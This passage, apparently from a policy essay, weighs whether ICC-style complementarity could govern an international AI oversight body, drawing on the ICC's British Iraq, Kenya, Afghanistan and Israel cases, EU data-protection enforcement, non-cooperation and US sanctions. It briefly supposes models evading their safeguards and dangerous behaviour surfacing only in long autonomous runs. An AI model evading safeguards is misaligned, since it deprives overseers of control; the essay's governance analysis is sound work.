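The ten days before anyone told the body are the same in both calendars, because a deadline starts only when somebody knows there is a problem. Registration helps with careless developers and lazy regulators. If this developer had registered its model honestly, the missing results would have been obvious on day 0 and the order could have come on day 2. But a developer that wanted to hide a model would not register it. The body would then depend on whistleblowers or intelligence from other governments, and the wait could as easily be 200 days as ten.

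The three weeks in the example also assume that the tests already exist and that the testers get access on the first day. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works on its own for days at a time. Adding testers would not shorten that time much, and testers who stop early may miss the behaviour.

Hearing the other side takes at least a few days, but the home state may have run tests it regards as secret, or the whistleblower may be wrong about how much computation the developer used. A judge who skipped the hearing would sometimes stop a harmless model, and governments would soon lose patience with a body that did this often.

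Some harm also happens faster than any procedure can respond. A developer can publish a model's weights, or a thief can copy them, within hours. An order issued on day 12 protects against the risks of continued use, but not against harm that happened on day 3. Only a rule that forbids using a model until someone has approved it could prevent that earlier harm, and complementarity does not require prior approval.

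### How much of the original rule is left

Supporters of complementarity can fairly reply that the principle does not require the ICC's slowness. The Rome Statute sets no time limit for preliminary examinations, but a new treaty could. The experts who reviewed the Court advised against binding limits, because a hostile government could delay its cooperation until the time ran out. They preferred a plan for each examination that assumes it will last no more than two years. But the risk of stalling arises when the deadline applies to the international body. In the faster AI calendar, the deadline applies to the home state and failing to respond counts against it, so it gains nothing by stalling.

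Firm deadlines might also make governments act sooner. International Justice Monitor suggests that tighter timelines could press some states to act decisively instead of "just inching forward to earn a stamp of 'some progress'". The imaginary regulator, with its request for documents, is much like the states that inch forward. A regulator that had already run the tests could answer within 48 hours, and its companies would never receive an order.

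The presumption of failure is a fairly small change from ICC practice, because the Kenyan and Philippine rulings already make the state prove that it is investigating. The faster rules differ more in what happens while the two sides argue. The ICC's investigation usually stops during that time, so delay helps the state, whereas under the faster rules the model stays switched off and delay hurts the state's company.

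Under the faster rules, governments would lose the reassurance that complementarity was supposed to give them, that nobody would interfere until a judge had found their own proceedings missing or false. A judge could stop the most valuable product of an American or Chinese company after a tip and two days without a response. A rival government might send such tips to bring this about. The body could ask for evidence with every referral, but a demanding standard would slow it down again.

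Registration also changes the rule, because a body that checks whether every large model has test results is already doing a simple form of continuous review.

What remains of complementarity still has some value. National authorities would do all the routine testing, and the body would have no say over a model that its home state had properly tested. Even on day 50, a state that had begun to act could get its case back. But the order on day 12 is a direct power over a developer, and calling it complementarity would not make it easier for governments to accept.

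The pause could lapse after 30 days unless a full panel of judges renewed it, much as the emergency changes in the MIRI draft lapse without the council's approval. A wrong order would then delay the company by a month at most. But a regulator that wanted to protect its company might promise to test the model, wait for the month to pass and then do nothing. The panel would therefore have to renew the pause until it had the test results, even if the promise seemed sincere.

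## Does the rule treat weak and powerful states alike?

Strict deadlines do little good if an international body applies them only to governments too weak to resist. Critics have accused the ICC of this for most of its history, and its list of suspects long supported them. Until June 2022, every person the Court had publicly accused was African.

### Where the Court has acted

By the autumn of 2026, the Prosecutor had opened 18 investigations, and the Court had publicly named 76 suspects. The table shows how the investigations began.

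| Region | Investigations | Country's own government asked | Security Council referred | Other states referred | Prosecutor's own initiative | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 58 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Latin America | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 76 |

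The Court's first suspects from outside Africa were three men accused over the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia. Warrants followed for Putin in 2023, Netanyahu and his former defence minister Yoav Gallant in 2024, and Duterte and four Taliban leaders in 2025. Since June 2022 the judges have issued warrants for 18 people outside Africa and eight in Africa, all in Libya. The newest investigation, which opened in March 2026, concerns deportations from Belarus. Lithuania had asked for it, according to its Ministry of Justice's *The International Criminal Court has opened an investigation into crimes against humanity*.

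Alice Banens, a lawyer at Amnesty International, says in DW's *Why do most African countries stay with the ICC?* (2026) that the Court now has more active investigations outside Africa than in it. By the autumn, however, Duterte was the only one of the 18 in custody, and everyone the Court had convicted was African.

### The African Union's complaint

The Court's relations with the African Union broke down over Sudan. When the judges issued a warrant for President Omar al-Bashir in 2009, Jean Ping, who chaired the Union's commission, complained that international justice seemed to fight impunity only in Africa, as if nothing were happening in Iraq, Gaza, Colombia or the Caucasus. At a Union summit in May 2013, the Ethiopian prime minister, Hailemariam Desalegn, said that the prosecutions had become "some kind of race hunting". Chad made a milder complaint when it announced in July 2026 that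 it was leaving the Court.

Jeangène Vilmer (2016), in *The African Union and the International Criminal Court*, accepts that the Court concentrated on Africa but gives several innocent reasons. Africa had more member states than any other region, more of the relevant crimes after 2002, and many weak national courts. Above all, African governments often asked the Prosecutor to investigate. Uganda, Congo, Mali and the Central African Republic (twice) referred their own countries, and Côte d'Ivoire accepted the Court's jurisdiction before it joined. The Security Council referred Darfur and Libya, and no African member of the Council voted against either referral, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Africa and the ICC*.

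Some African governments have referred their own countries to the Court, which is a good answer to the charge that Europeans imposed it on Africa but a weaker answer to the charge of selectivity, because a government that refers its own country usually wants its opponents prosecuted. Jeangène Vilmer writes that Moreno Ocampo, then the Prosecutor, accepted this because he needed cases for a new court, and that he pursued rebels and ignored crimes by government forces. Jeangène Vilmer also suggests that Moreno Ocampo probably chose Ituri, in eastern Congo, over neighbouring Kivu partly because investigating there would produce less evidence against President Joseph Kabila. The 11 people the Court has accused in Uganda and Congo were all members of rebel groups or militias.

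A 2013 paper from Chatham House, a London think tank, makes the same point about referrals. It also suggests that the more serious question about bias is why the Prosecutor left other parts of the world alone.

### Why the test may tilt

Part of the answer may lie in Article 17, which asks whether a state is unwilling or unable to prosecute. Judges can see closed courts and prisons outside government control when a justice system collapses, but when a working system protects a suspect, they have to infer a motive from files that the state itself produced. Jeangène Vilmer concedes that Western states often have the capacity but not always the will to prosecute, and says that a lack of will is "harder to demonstrate".

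If inability is easier to prove than unwillingness, even honest judges could take more cases from weak states than from strong ones. As an invented example, suppose ten weak states each fail to deal with one case because they are unable to, and ten strong states each fail because they are unwilling. If the court can prove inability in nine cases but unwillingness in only three, it will take 12 cases, nine of them from weak states.

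In practice, ICC judges have hardly ever relied on a state's inability to prosecute. Most African cases reached the Court because nobody was investigating them or because the government wanted the Court to take them. Weakness mattered at the earlier step, when the Court asks whether a state is investigating at all, because a state with few investigators has no files to show. A rich state can open an inquiry, appoint a team and write reports, as the United Kingdom did over Iraq, and the Court then has to ask whether the effort is sincere.

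### British soldiers in Iraq

British forces occupied Basra and the surrounding region of southern Iraq after the invasion of March 2003. Britain has joined the Court, while Iraq and the United States have not, so the Prosecutor could examine what British soldiers did in Iraq but not what American soldiers did.

Moreno Ocampo closed a first examination in February 2006. He had reason to believe that British forces had unlawfully killed between four and twelve people and mistreated a few others, but he thought this was not grave enough, because the court's other investigations each involved thousands of killings. Three years later he charged Abu Garda over the deaths of twelve peacekeepers. The victims' role as peacekeepers may justify the difference, but the two decisions show how much discretion the gravity condition leaves the prosecutor.

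In January 2014 the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) and the British law firm Public Interest Lawyers sent the Court a much larger file on the abuse of detainees. Bensouda reopened the examination that May and closed it again on 9 December 2020 with a 184-page report.

She found a reasonable basis to believe that British soldiers had killed at least seven people in their custody between April and September 2003, and had tortured or otherwise mistreated at least 54 detainees between 2003 and 2009. She found the same basis to believe that at least seven detainees at a base called Camp Breadbasket had suffered rape or other sexual violence. These cases were only a sample, and this time she found the crimes grave enough for the Court. She also found that failures by commanders and civilian supervisors had contributed to the crimes, and that the army had at first made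 no genuine effort to investigate independently.

The British authorities had been busy since then. In 2010 the government set up the Iraq Historic Allegations Team, after victims had won a series of court cases. Chiarini (2021), in *Human Rights vs Complementarity*, sets out what happened to its work:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Allegations the team received | More than 3,600 |
| Closed at the first assessment | 1,667 |
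| Closed after a further assessment, before any investigation | 661 |
| Closed during an investigation | 39 |
| Allegations that a smaller military police unit inherited in 2017 | 1,260 |
| Cases sent to military prosecutors | 4 |
| Prosecutions | 0 |

The only conviction came from an earlier case. In 2007 a court martial sentenced Corporal Donald Payne to a year in prison for inhuman treatment after the death of Baha Mousa, a hotel worker whom soldiers had beaten over 36 hours. The judge blamed the lack of evidence against others on "a more or less obvious closing of ranks".

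British officials described their investigations as "complementarity in action", according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Complementarity (in)action in the UK?*. Bensouda agreed that Britain had not been inactive, so she had to ask whether its investigations were genuine. Chiarini, an Italian lawyer, says that no earlier examination had depended mainly on whether a state was unwilling to investigate or prosecute genuinely. Bensouda checked the investigations against Article 17's signs of unwillingness and found faults, but not enough to prove that anyone had meant to protect the soldiers. She concluded that the Court could not take any of the cases. The ICC says that the Prosecutor may reconsider if new facts emerge.

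Human Rights Watch (2020) said that the decision "defies belief". It argued that the office had set an almost impossible standard by requiring proof, before it had full powers to investigate, of an active attempt to shield the suspect in each case. The office also considered each decision not to prosecute separately and neglected the political context. Ministers had called the claims vexatious, and in 2017 the defence secretary closed the allegations team after a campaign by members of parliament and newspapers. There was no sign that the police had investigated any minister.

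Schueller (2020), in *The ICC, British War Crimes in Iraq and a Very British Tradition*, points to a more troubling pattern. The military police failed to collect evidence in the early years, so later investigators could truthfully say they had too little to build cases. A state could thus avoid a finding of unwillingness because its earlier unwillingness to investigate had left too little evidence. Schueller works for ECCHR, which had filed the complaint, but Bensouda's findings about the army's first response support much of his argument.

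Critics also think Prosecutor Bensouda used the wrong standard of proof. Meloni (2021), who helped write ECCHR's request to reopen the case, argues in *Never Two Without Three* that Bensouda needed only a reasonable basis to believe that Britain was unwilling. Bensouda required stronger proof, partly because she expected Britain to demand that she defer to its investigations and wanted a case that would survive that challenge.

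Chiarini defends Bensouda's decision to close the file. He argues that the ICC is not a human rights court that judges the quality of national proceedings, and that governments will distrust it if it ignores the limits in its own treaty. He also thinks it is better to settle such questions early than after an investigation that ends the same way. His argument is a fair reading of the *Al-Senussi* judgment, which protected Libya's flawed trial because Libya was sincere. But Bensouda could have asked the judges for permission to investigate and let them decide what unwillingness means. Because she closed the file herself, no judge ruled on that question.

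Kenya had a much harder time than Britain because the judges required it to show concrete steps against six named people. Bensouda had no named suspects in the British case, so she assessed Britain's system as a whole, which is roughly what Newton wanted the Court to do for all states at this stage. If she had built a potential case around particular commanders or ministers, as Moreno Ocampo did in Kenya, Britain might well have counted as inactive.

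It is impossible to know whether Britain's influence affected the outcome. The legal scholar Obel Hansen observed that the Prosecutor's office has an interest in good relations with powerful states that support the Court, but that an open file on Britain also helped it answer the charge of unfairly targeting Africa. The threat of reopening the file may have helped preserve Britain's ability to prosecute war crimes. Bensouda warned that the government's proposed time limit on prosecuting crimes committed overseas could bring the cases back to The Hague. Parliament passed the law in 2021 only after the government had agreed to exempt war crimes from the law's presumption against prosecution.

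### The United States and Israel

Complementarity did not decide how the Court treated American forces. In March 2020 its appeals judges authorised an Afghanistan investigation covering the Taliban, Afghan government forces, the American military and the CIA. The Trump administration imposed sanctions on the Court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, that year. In September 2021, three months after he replaced her, Karim Khan said he would concentrate on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State and "deprioritise" the rest.

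The Prosecutor gave the Court's limited resources and the gravity of the crimes as his reasons for leaving out American and Afghan forces, according to Dawn's *ICC prosecutor seeks to resume Afghanistan war crimes probe*. He later defended the choice by saying that the Taliban and Islamic State had committed the worst crimes (Dawn's *ICC prosecutor defends dropping US from Afghan probe* (2021)). They probably had, and the Taliban had just taken over the country, so nobody there would try its members. But a Prosecutor who always put the gravest crimes first would seldom reach those of a powerful army that mostly obeys the law. Amnesty International's *Afghanistan* warned that leaving out the American and Afghan forces would raise serious questions about the office's legitimacy.

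Khan gave alleged crimes by Americans the lowest priority without having to find that the United States had investigated them properly or to get a judge's approval. The four suspects the Court has since named in its Afghanistan investigation are all Taliban leaders.

The warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant are the best evidence against the charge that the Court spares powerful states and their allies. Israel has not joined the Court, but Palestine has. When the Prosecutor opened an investigation in March 2021 and notified Israel, Israel did not ask the Court to defer to Israeli proceedings. In 2024, after Khan had applied for the warrants, Israel argued that the Court had no jurisdiction. It also argued that the war that began in October 2023 was a new situation, so it should get a new notice and another month to claim the cases. On 21 November 2024 the judges rejected both arguments and issued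 the warrants. In April 2025 the appeals judges sent the question of jurisdiction back to the lower chamber, and that December they rejected the argument about notice.

Israel's courts can try politicians. They have sent one former prime minister to prison, and Netanyahu has been on trial for corruption since 2020. But that trial does not cover the ICC's accusation that he used starvation as a method of war. No Israeli prosecutor appeared to be investigating him or Gallant over that accusation, so the Court never had to decide whether Israel was unwilling. Israel could have made the case much harder for the Court to pursue by opening such an investigation, as Britain had done over Iraq.

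The case has made little progress since. According to Opinio Juris' *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges Against Netanyahu* (2026), there was no sign in August 2026 that the deputy prosecutors, who have run the office since Khan stepped aside, planned to take the next step, asking judges to confirm the charges. Judges can confirm charges in a suspect's absence, as they did in 2025 for Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army. But the Prosecutor waited 17 years after Kony's warrant to request this, so the 21-month delay in Netanyahu's case is weak evidence of favouritism.

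### The strong states have the AI companies

The states whose criminal justice systems fail most visibly are also places where terrible crimes happen, so a court that deals mainly with weak states still reaches many of the worst cases. The most dangerous AI models, however, come from the United States and China, which have working courts, capable engineers and a great deal of money.

Both governments also depend on their AI companies for tax revenue and military technology. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A regulator that withdraws a company's best model may be taking away a tool that its own country's military uses.

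Most disputes would therefore look more like the British case than like Libya's. The home state would have an institute, test reports and a procedure for complaints. Suppose its regulator receives 400 reports of models evading their safeguards. It closes 350 after a first reading, looks more closely at the rest, sends four to its enforcement branch and issues no orders. It explains every decision in writing. Under the standard Bensouda applied, an international body would have to prove that somebody meant to protect the company. It might have no evidence of this, and the regulator might sincerely believe that the incidents were harmless.

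Governments could also treat their own companies unequally, and might welcome an investigation of one they disliked, as Uganda welcomed the ICC's pursuit of rebels.

### How the EU supervises companies through one home regulator

The European Union has tried to solve a similar problem with companies. Its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gives each company that operates across borders one lead regulator, in the country of its main European office. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that country is Ireland, whose government depends heavily on tax from such companies.

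The lead regulator must send the other national regulators a draft of its decision, and they have four weeks to object. If the lead does not accept an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit. The board normally has one month to settle it by a two-thirds majority, or two months for a complex case. If it cannot reach that majority in time, a simple majority is enough. The lead regulator must then issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

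The board made nine such rulings by the end of 2023, and eight of them concerned Irish drafts. The table covers five of the eight, with the separate rulings on Facebook's and Instagram's advertising combined in one row:

| Company and issue | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information (2021) | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
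| Facebook and Instagram, personalised advertising (2023) | €46 million to €59 million in total | €390 million |
| Facebook, sending data to the United States (2023) | None, only an order to stop | €1.2 billion |

The board had to decide only whether Ireland's draft was right, not whether Ireland was protecting anyone. The result would have been the same whether Ireland proposed lower fines to please the companies or because its lawyers honestly read the law differently. This is the most useful lesson for an AI body, because reviewing the decision itself avoids having to prove a state's motive, which the ICC's Prosecutor could not do in the British case.

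The system also seems to have changed the Irish regulator. Its later fines, including €310 million for LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million for TikTok in 2025, drew no objections from other countries' regulators. In August 2024 it went to court to stop the social network X from training its Grok model on Europeans' posts, and within days X agreed to stop. Ireland has now imposed most of the large fines under the regulation, about €4 billion in all, but has collected very little because the companies appeal.

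The regulator did not always accept correction. When the board told it to open a wider investigation of Meta, it sued the board and lost the case in January 2025.

Delay has been the worst problem. In June 2013 the campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook's data transfers to the United States, and the €1.2 billion fine came almost ten years later. His organisation filed complaints about Facebook's and Instagram's advertising on the day the regulation took effect, and they took more than four and a half years to decide. The board can overrule a regulator's draft decision but has much less power when the regulator has not written one.

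In an emergency, a national regulator may ban a practice on its own territory for up to three months and ask the board to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. In July 2023 Norway, which takes part in the system without being an EU member, banned Meta from using Norwegians' behaviour to target advertising without their consent. In October the board told Ireland to impose a ban throughout the area within two weeks. Hamburg's regulator had used the same procedure against WhatsApp in 2021, but the board refused to extend its ban. Norway's request took more than three months, but Norwegians had some protection in the meantime.

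Companies can also choose their regulator. At the end of March 2023, the Italian regulator ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about four weeks. Italy could act alone because OpenAI had no European office, and so no lead regulator. OpenAI then set up in Dublin, and the Irish regulator has been its lead regulator since February 2024.

In late 2025 the EU adopted a reform that gives lead regulators a deadline. From April 2027 they should normally finish a cross-border investigation within 15 months, or 12 in simple cases, and may take a further 12 months over the most complex ones. They will also have to tell the other regulators early on what they see as the main issues, which should prevent some disputes at the end. This will help people with privacy complaints, but 27 months would be too slow for an AI model, since its successor would be out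 long before then.

The EU's newer laws put the European Commission, rather than home regulators, in charge of supervising the most powerful technology companies. The Commission directly supervises the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act of 2022 and general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Governments concluded that home regulators should not have the first claim over the biggest companies, even among countries that share a parliament and a supreme court.

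### Is partial enforcement good enough?

Defenders of the ICC say selective justice is better than none. The children Lubanga used as soldiers gained something from his conviction, and leaving him free because nobody could try an American general would not have helped them. National police forces also fail to catch some criminals, but few people think they should stop arresting others for that reason. The Coalition for the ICC therefore wants more prosecutions in more places.

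The case for accepting uneven enforcement is weaker for AI. Each war crimes trial has value on its own, but a safety rule protects people only if it covers the models most likely to hurt them. A body that could discipline developers in France, Canada and South Korea but not in the United States or China would miss most frontier models. It would also restrict smaller companies while their larger rivals continued unchecked, and the French, Canadian and South Korean governments would soon question their membership.

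Enforcement that covers only smaller states might still be worth having. A company in one of these states could release a dangerous model with open weights, and an international body could help or step in if the national regulator was weak. Smaller states might accept this even without the great powers, because it would protect them from one another. But it would be dishonest to present the arrangement as control of frontier AI.

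### What could reduce the bias

The most important safeguard would be to drop the question of the home state's motive. The treaty could list the tests a model must pass and say that a home state has failed if the model remains in use without passing them. A state could then no longer defend itself as Britain did, by saying that its investigators had tried and found too little evidence. Governments would still argue about test results, but engineers can help settle those arguments.

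The body's staff should also have less choice over what to examine. Khan could put American forces last because all prosecutors have to set priorities. An AI body could avoid this by checking every frontier model in the order companies registered them. If the staff wanted to close a file, they would have to publish their reasons, and any member could ask judges to overrule them. At the ICC, a state that has referred a situation can ask the judges to review a decision not to investigate, but the judges can usually only tell the Prosecutor to reconsider. According to Meloni, the organisations that brought the British case had no direct remedy.

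Members could also borrow the EU's system of objections. Each home state would send the other members its draft decision on a model, and a majority could change the decision. The home state should have no vote on its own companies. The EU's board struggled with regulators that produced no draft, so a missed deadline should count as a decision that the model is unsafe.

National regulators in Europe accept being outvoted because they share a legal system and because losing a vote does their governments little harm. The United States would not let a majority of foreign regulators withdraw an American model that the US military used, and China would not let them withdraw a Chinese model in the same position. Sensitive test results would make even exchanging drafts hard.

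Rivalry between powerful states may help a little. Most powerful states could stay out of the ICC because they had little to gain from it, but the United States and China each have a strong interest in knowing whether the other's models are safe. If each could object to the other's decisions, neither could quietly excuse its own companies. They might also object out of spite, or agree to overlook each other's failures. A panel of neutral testers that both had accepted in advance could quickly dismiss bad objections. To counter collusion, the treaty would have to let smaller members object too.

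## Do governments cooperate with the international body?

A panel of testers can rule that a model is unsafe, but someone then has to make the company withdraw it. The ICC has the same problem in every case, because it has no police to arrest suspects and its investigators usually need a government's help to search a house or obtain bank records.

### The duty to cooperate

The Rome Statute obliges member states to "cooperate fully" with the Court. They must arrest suspects on their territory and hand them over. On request, they must question witnesses, search premises, freeze assets and supply records. Their national law must contain procedures for all of this, but by October 2024 only 59 of the 124 members had passed a law on cooperation.

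A member may refuse to give the Court documents that concern its national security, but it must first look for a compromise, such as a summary or a closed hearing. An AI regulator could claim that nearly all its test results fell under such an exception, because a detailed report on how a model helps hackers is itself useful to hackers. An AI treaty would at least have to let a few inspectors with security clearance read these reports.

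Countries that have not joined the Court have no duty to cooperate with it unless they agree to or the Security Council orders them to, as it ordered Sudan in 2005 and Libya in 2011.

When a member breaks its duty to cooperate and this keeps the Court from doing its work, the judges can make a formal finding. They may then refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties or, if the Security Council referred the situation to the Court, to the Council. The Statute attaches no penalty to the finding, so a member that lets a suspect go keeps its vote in the Assembly, which it would lose for falling two years behind on its payments.

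The Assembly adopted a procedure for these findings in 2011. Its 21-member steering committee, the Bureau, can invite the government to a meeting, and the Assembly can debate the matter and pass a resolution with recommendations. Human Rights Watch (2025), in a briefing note for that year's session, pointed out that the procedure does not prescribe any joint action by members. The Assembly had mostly just noted the findings in its yearly general resolution. The December 2025 session was the first in 24 years with a debate dedicated to non-cooperation, according to Human Rights Watch's *International Criminal Court Justice at Risk* (2025).

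### Suspects who travel

Roughly 30 of the 76 people the Court has publicly named were at large in the autumn of 2026. The count is inexact because the Court keeps some warrants secret and a few suspects may be dead. About half of the 30, including Putin and Netanyahu, are wanted in cases outside Africa.

ICC member states have a duty to arrest people the court wants, but none arrested Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, when he visited. Between his first warrant in March 2009 and his fall in April 2019, he travelled to at least nine of them: Chad, Kenya, Djibouti, Malawi, Nigeria, Congo, South Africa, Uganda and Jordan. In June 2015 a South African court ordered the government to keep him in the country while it considered the warrant, but he flew home from a military air base during the hearing. ICC judges found South Africa in breach but saw no point in referring it to the Security Council,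 which had by then held some two dozen meetings on Darfur without taking any measure against ICC members that had failed to arrest him. The Sudanese army has kept al-Bashir in custody since overthrowing him, but no Sudanese government has sent him to The Hague.

The main findings since then, with South Africa's and Jordan's for comparison, are these:

| Member | What it did | Ruling | What followed |
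|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Let al-Bashir leave, June 2015 | Breach, July 2017 | No referral |
| Jordan | Let al-Bashir attend a summit, March 2017 | Breach, December 2017 | Appeals judges cancelled the referral in 2019 |
| Mongolia | Received Putin, September 2024 | Breach, October 2024 | Referral to the Assembly |
| Hungary | Received Netanyahu, April 2025 | Breach, July 2025 | Referral to the Assembly |
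| Italy | Released a Libyan suspect, January 2025 | Breach, October 2025 | Judges asked for more information before deciding on a referral |
| Tajikistan | Received Putin, October 2025 | Judges rejected its defence, March 2026 | Notice of withdrawal, November 2026 |

These countries all had the police they needed to cooperate, but Mongolia buys almost all its fuel from Russia. Italian police arrested their suspect, Osama Elmasry Njeem, but the authorities released him two days later on procedural grounds and flew him to Libya on a state aircraft without telling the Court. Italy relies on Libyan forces to stop migrants from crossing the Mediterranean, which may explain why it returned him so quickly. In July 2025 Germany, which had less at stake, arrested another man whom the Court accuses of crimes at the same Libyan prison, and it handed him over that December.

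Human Rights Watch called other members' reaction to the visits and the release "mild and inconsistent". An election changed Hungary's position. Viktor Orbán's government had announced during Netanyahu's visit that it would leave the Court, but his successor, Péter Magyar, revoked the withdrawal on 29 May 2026, four days before it would have taken effect.

### Asking the state that failed

Complementarity makes cooperation harder. The Court takes a case because the government best placed to deal with it has not done so, and must then ask that same government for the suspect, the files and permission to visit. A government that has protected someone from its own courts will rarely hand that person over to the Court.

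In 2011 the ICC rejected Kenya's argument that Kenyan courts should handle the ICC's cases, but Kenya kept control of the evidence. In 2012 the Prosecutor asked for Uhuru Kenyatta's phone, bank, tax and land records. Kenyatta became president the following year. In December 2014 the Prosecutor dropped the charges against him for lack of evidence, and in 2016 the judges found that Kenya had breached its duty to cooperate. The case against William Ruto also collapsed in 2016, after important witnesses had withdrawn or changed their stories.

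The Rome Statute gives the Prosecutor more power when a member cannot cooperate than when it refuses to. If a member's institutions have collapsed and no authority can carry out a request, judges may let the Prosecutor investigate on its territory without its consent. If a member is merely unwilling, investigators can at most interview people who agree to talk and visit public places. This rule makes sense for a court that does not want to enter countries by force, but an AI body would mostly deal with home states whose institutions work, so it could rarely use the broader power.

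Some governments do help. Congo wanted the ICC to try Katanga, and Uganda wanted it to pursue the Lord's Resistance Army. In the Philippines, Duterte's successor, who had fallen out with the Duterte family, let the police put Duterte on a plane. Even there, cooperation depends on domestic politics. In May 2026 the Court published a warrant for Ronald dela Rosa, Duterte's former police chief and now a senator. The Senate refused to authorise his arrest. Two days later, an attempt to seize him in the Senate building ended in a shootout, and he fled.

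An AI body that took over a case would need access to the model, the developer's logs and engineers, and the regulator's file. A home state that had ignored the developer's skipped tests would have little reason to provide this access, and could forbid the company from providing it on national security grounds. A new government might hand over the evidence, but a change of government could take years, and developers release new models every few months.

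### Seven members on their way out

A member can also leave the Court. Seven have given notice since June 2026, but none of these withdrawals has taken effect, because the Rome Statute delays each one by a year.

| Member | Notice | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Niger | 18 June 2026 | 18 June 2027 |
| Burkina Faso | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 |
| Mali | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 |
| Venezuela | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2027 |
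| Chad | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2027 |
| Nauru | 23 September 2026 | 23 September 2027 |
| Tajikistan | 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2027 |

The seven withdrawing states must still cooperate until their withdrawals take effect, and leaving does not end cases already under way. Only Burundi, in 2017, and the Philippines, in 2019, have completed a withdrawal, so the Court still had 125 members in December 2026.

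The reasons for leaving vary. The military rulers of Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali called the Court an instrument of "neo-colonialist repression" when they announced their plans to leave in September 2025. Venezuela is under investigation, and Tajikistan gave notice during another visit by Putin. American pressure also played a part. In July 2026 the United States started a campaign to persuade members to leave, and it asked Chad directly. Nauru's president announced his country's departure at the UN General Assembly on the day Trump called on governments to quit. Uganda, the first country to refer its own situation to the Court, may follow. Its army chief and foreign minister want to leave, but its justice minister does not.

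A country could leave an AI agreement as soon as the international body started looking into that country's leading AI company. A longer notice period would help only if the other members could still act against the company after its government stopped cooperating.

### The American sanctions

The United States has gone much further than withholding help. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing asset freezes and entry bans against people who work for the Court or support it. By November, according to Human Rights Watch, the United States had sanctioned the Prosecutor, Karim Khan, his two deputies, six judges, a United Nations human rights expert and three Palestinian organisations. Americans and American companies may not do business with anyone under sanctions. Many foreign banks also avoid them for fear of losing access to the American banking system, and two of the Palestinian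 groups reported that banks had closed their accounts. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email, although Microsoft says it never stopped serving the Court.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. The measures will punish companies and individuals that provide services to it. Until 7 April 2027 an exemption allows the minimum transactions the Court needs to keep working, according to 凤凰网's *国际刑事法院将与美谈判，力争解除制裁* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Kyodo news agency. After that date, banks, insurers and software companies would have to choose between serving the Court and doing business in the United States.

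The Court was already short of leadership. In July 2026 the states parties removed Khan as Prosecutor. He had been on leave since May 2025 while United Nations investigators looked into allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denied.

The United States argues that a treaty binds only the states that accept it. It never ratified the Rome Statute, so in its view the Court has no authority over American soldiers or officials, wherever they serve, or over Israelis. The United States also says that its own courts deal with crimes by its forces. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that it wants the Court's powers to apply only to nationals of member states.

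The Court replies that its power over foreigners comes from where the crime took place. An American who robs a bank in Paris can be tried in a French court, although the United States never agreed to French criminal law. On this view, France may delegate its power over crimes on its soil to an international court, even when the accused is American. The Court has called the sanctions an assault on "the very foundations of the international legal order".

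The disagreement is about whether a state can delegate its power to try a foreigner who was acting for his government. The United States often signs agreements with countries that host its troops, under which it alone may try them, and some American lawyers argue that a host cannot pass on a power it has given up. The appeals judges left that question for later when they authorised the Afghanistan investigation in 2020. By December 2026, judges had closed the part of the investigation that could have covered American troops, so the question may never come up there. The sanctions stayed in place despite the closure.

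An AI body could avoid much of this argument if it dealt only with what companies do in member states. Governments, including the American one, apply their product rules to foreign goods. American inspectors may test a Japanese car sold in Ohio, for example, even if Japan has joined no treaty allowing it. The argument would be much stronger against a body that ordered an American company to stop a training run in Texas when the United States had not joined.

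### What the Assembly did

The Assembly's Bureau said in October that it regretted the sanctions and called for their immediate revocation, according to the ICC. *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) criticised the Assembly's response. Shortly before the annual session, Mark Kersten warned in *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (Justice in Conflict, 2026) of growing signs that members were preparing to change the Rome Statute to satisfy Trump.

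The Assembly's session opened on 30 November. It had been planned for New York but moved to The Hague because of the sanctions on elected officials and visa restrictions on some delegates, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). On 7 December the Assembly's members unanimously approved a resolution that gives priority to getting the sanctions lifted and sets up a contact group of up to 11 states, including the Netherlands, to talk to countries outside the Court. The group cannot make decisions for the Assembly's members and will report monthly, according to Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). The Assembly planned to choose the group's members by 21 December. The resolution also condemns the push for withdrawals, according to 凤凰网, but does not name the United States.

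The Assembly did not adopt the American demands, and the resolution reaffirms that the Court can prosecute sitting heads of state. In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin had all called for the Court to lose this power. Several diplomats told van den Berg privately that the rule could be "clarified" for leaders of countries outside the Court, so the members' unity may not last until April.

The EU has a stronger defence than a contact group in its "blocking statute", which forbids companies in the Union to comply with foreign sanctions that the European Commission has listed. By November 2025 the Commission had not listed the American sanctions on the Court, despite requests from the European Parliament and some governments. Even if it did, a bank that earns far more in New York than in The Hague might still comply with the sanctions.

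The episode is discouraging for anyone who wants to model an AI body on the ICC. The body would need bank accounts, email and a great deal of computing power to test models. If it bought the computing power from an American cloud company, the United States could stop its testing with a single order. To avoid this, the body would have to own its hardware or rent it from companies that do little business in America. It would also hold secrets worth stealing, and spies have already broken into the ICC's computers twice, in 2023 and 2025.

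### Making governments want to cooperate

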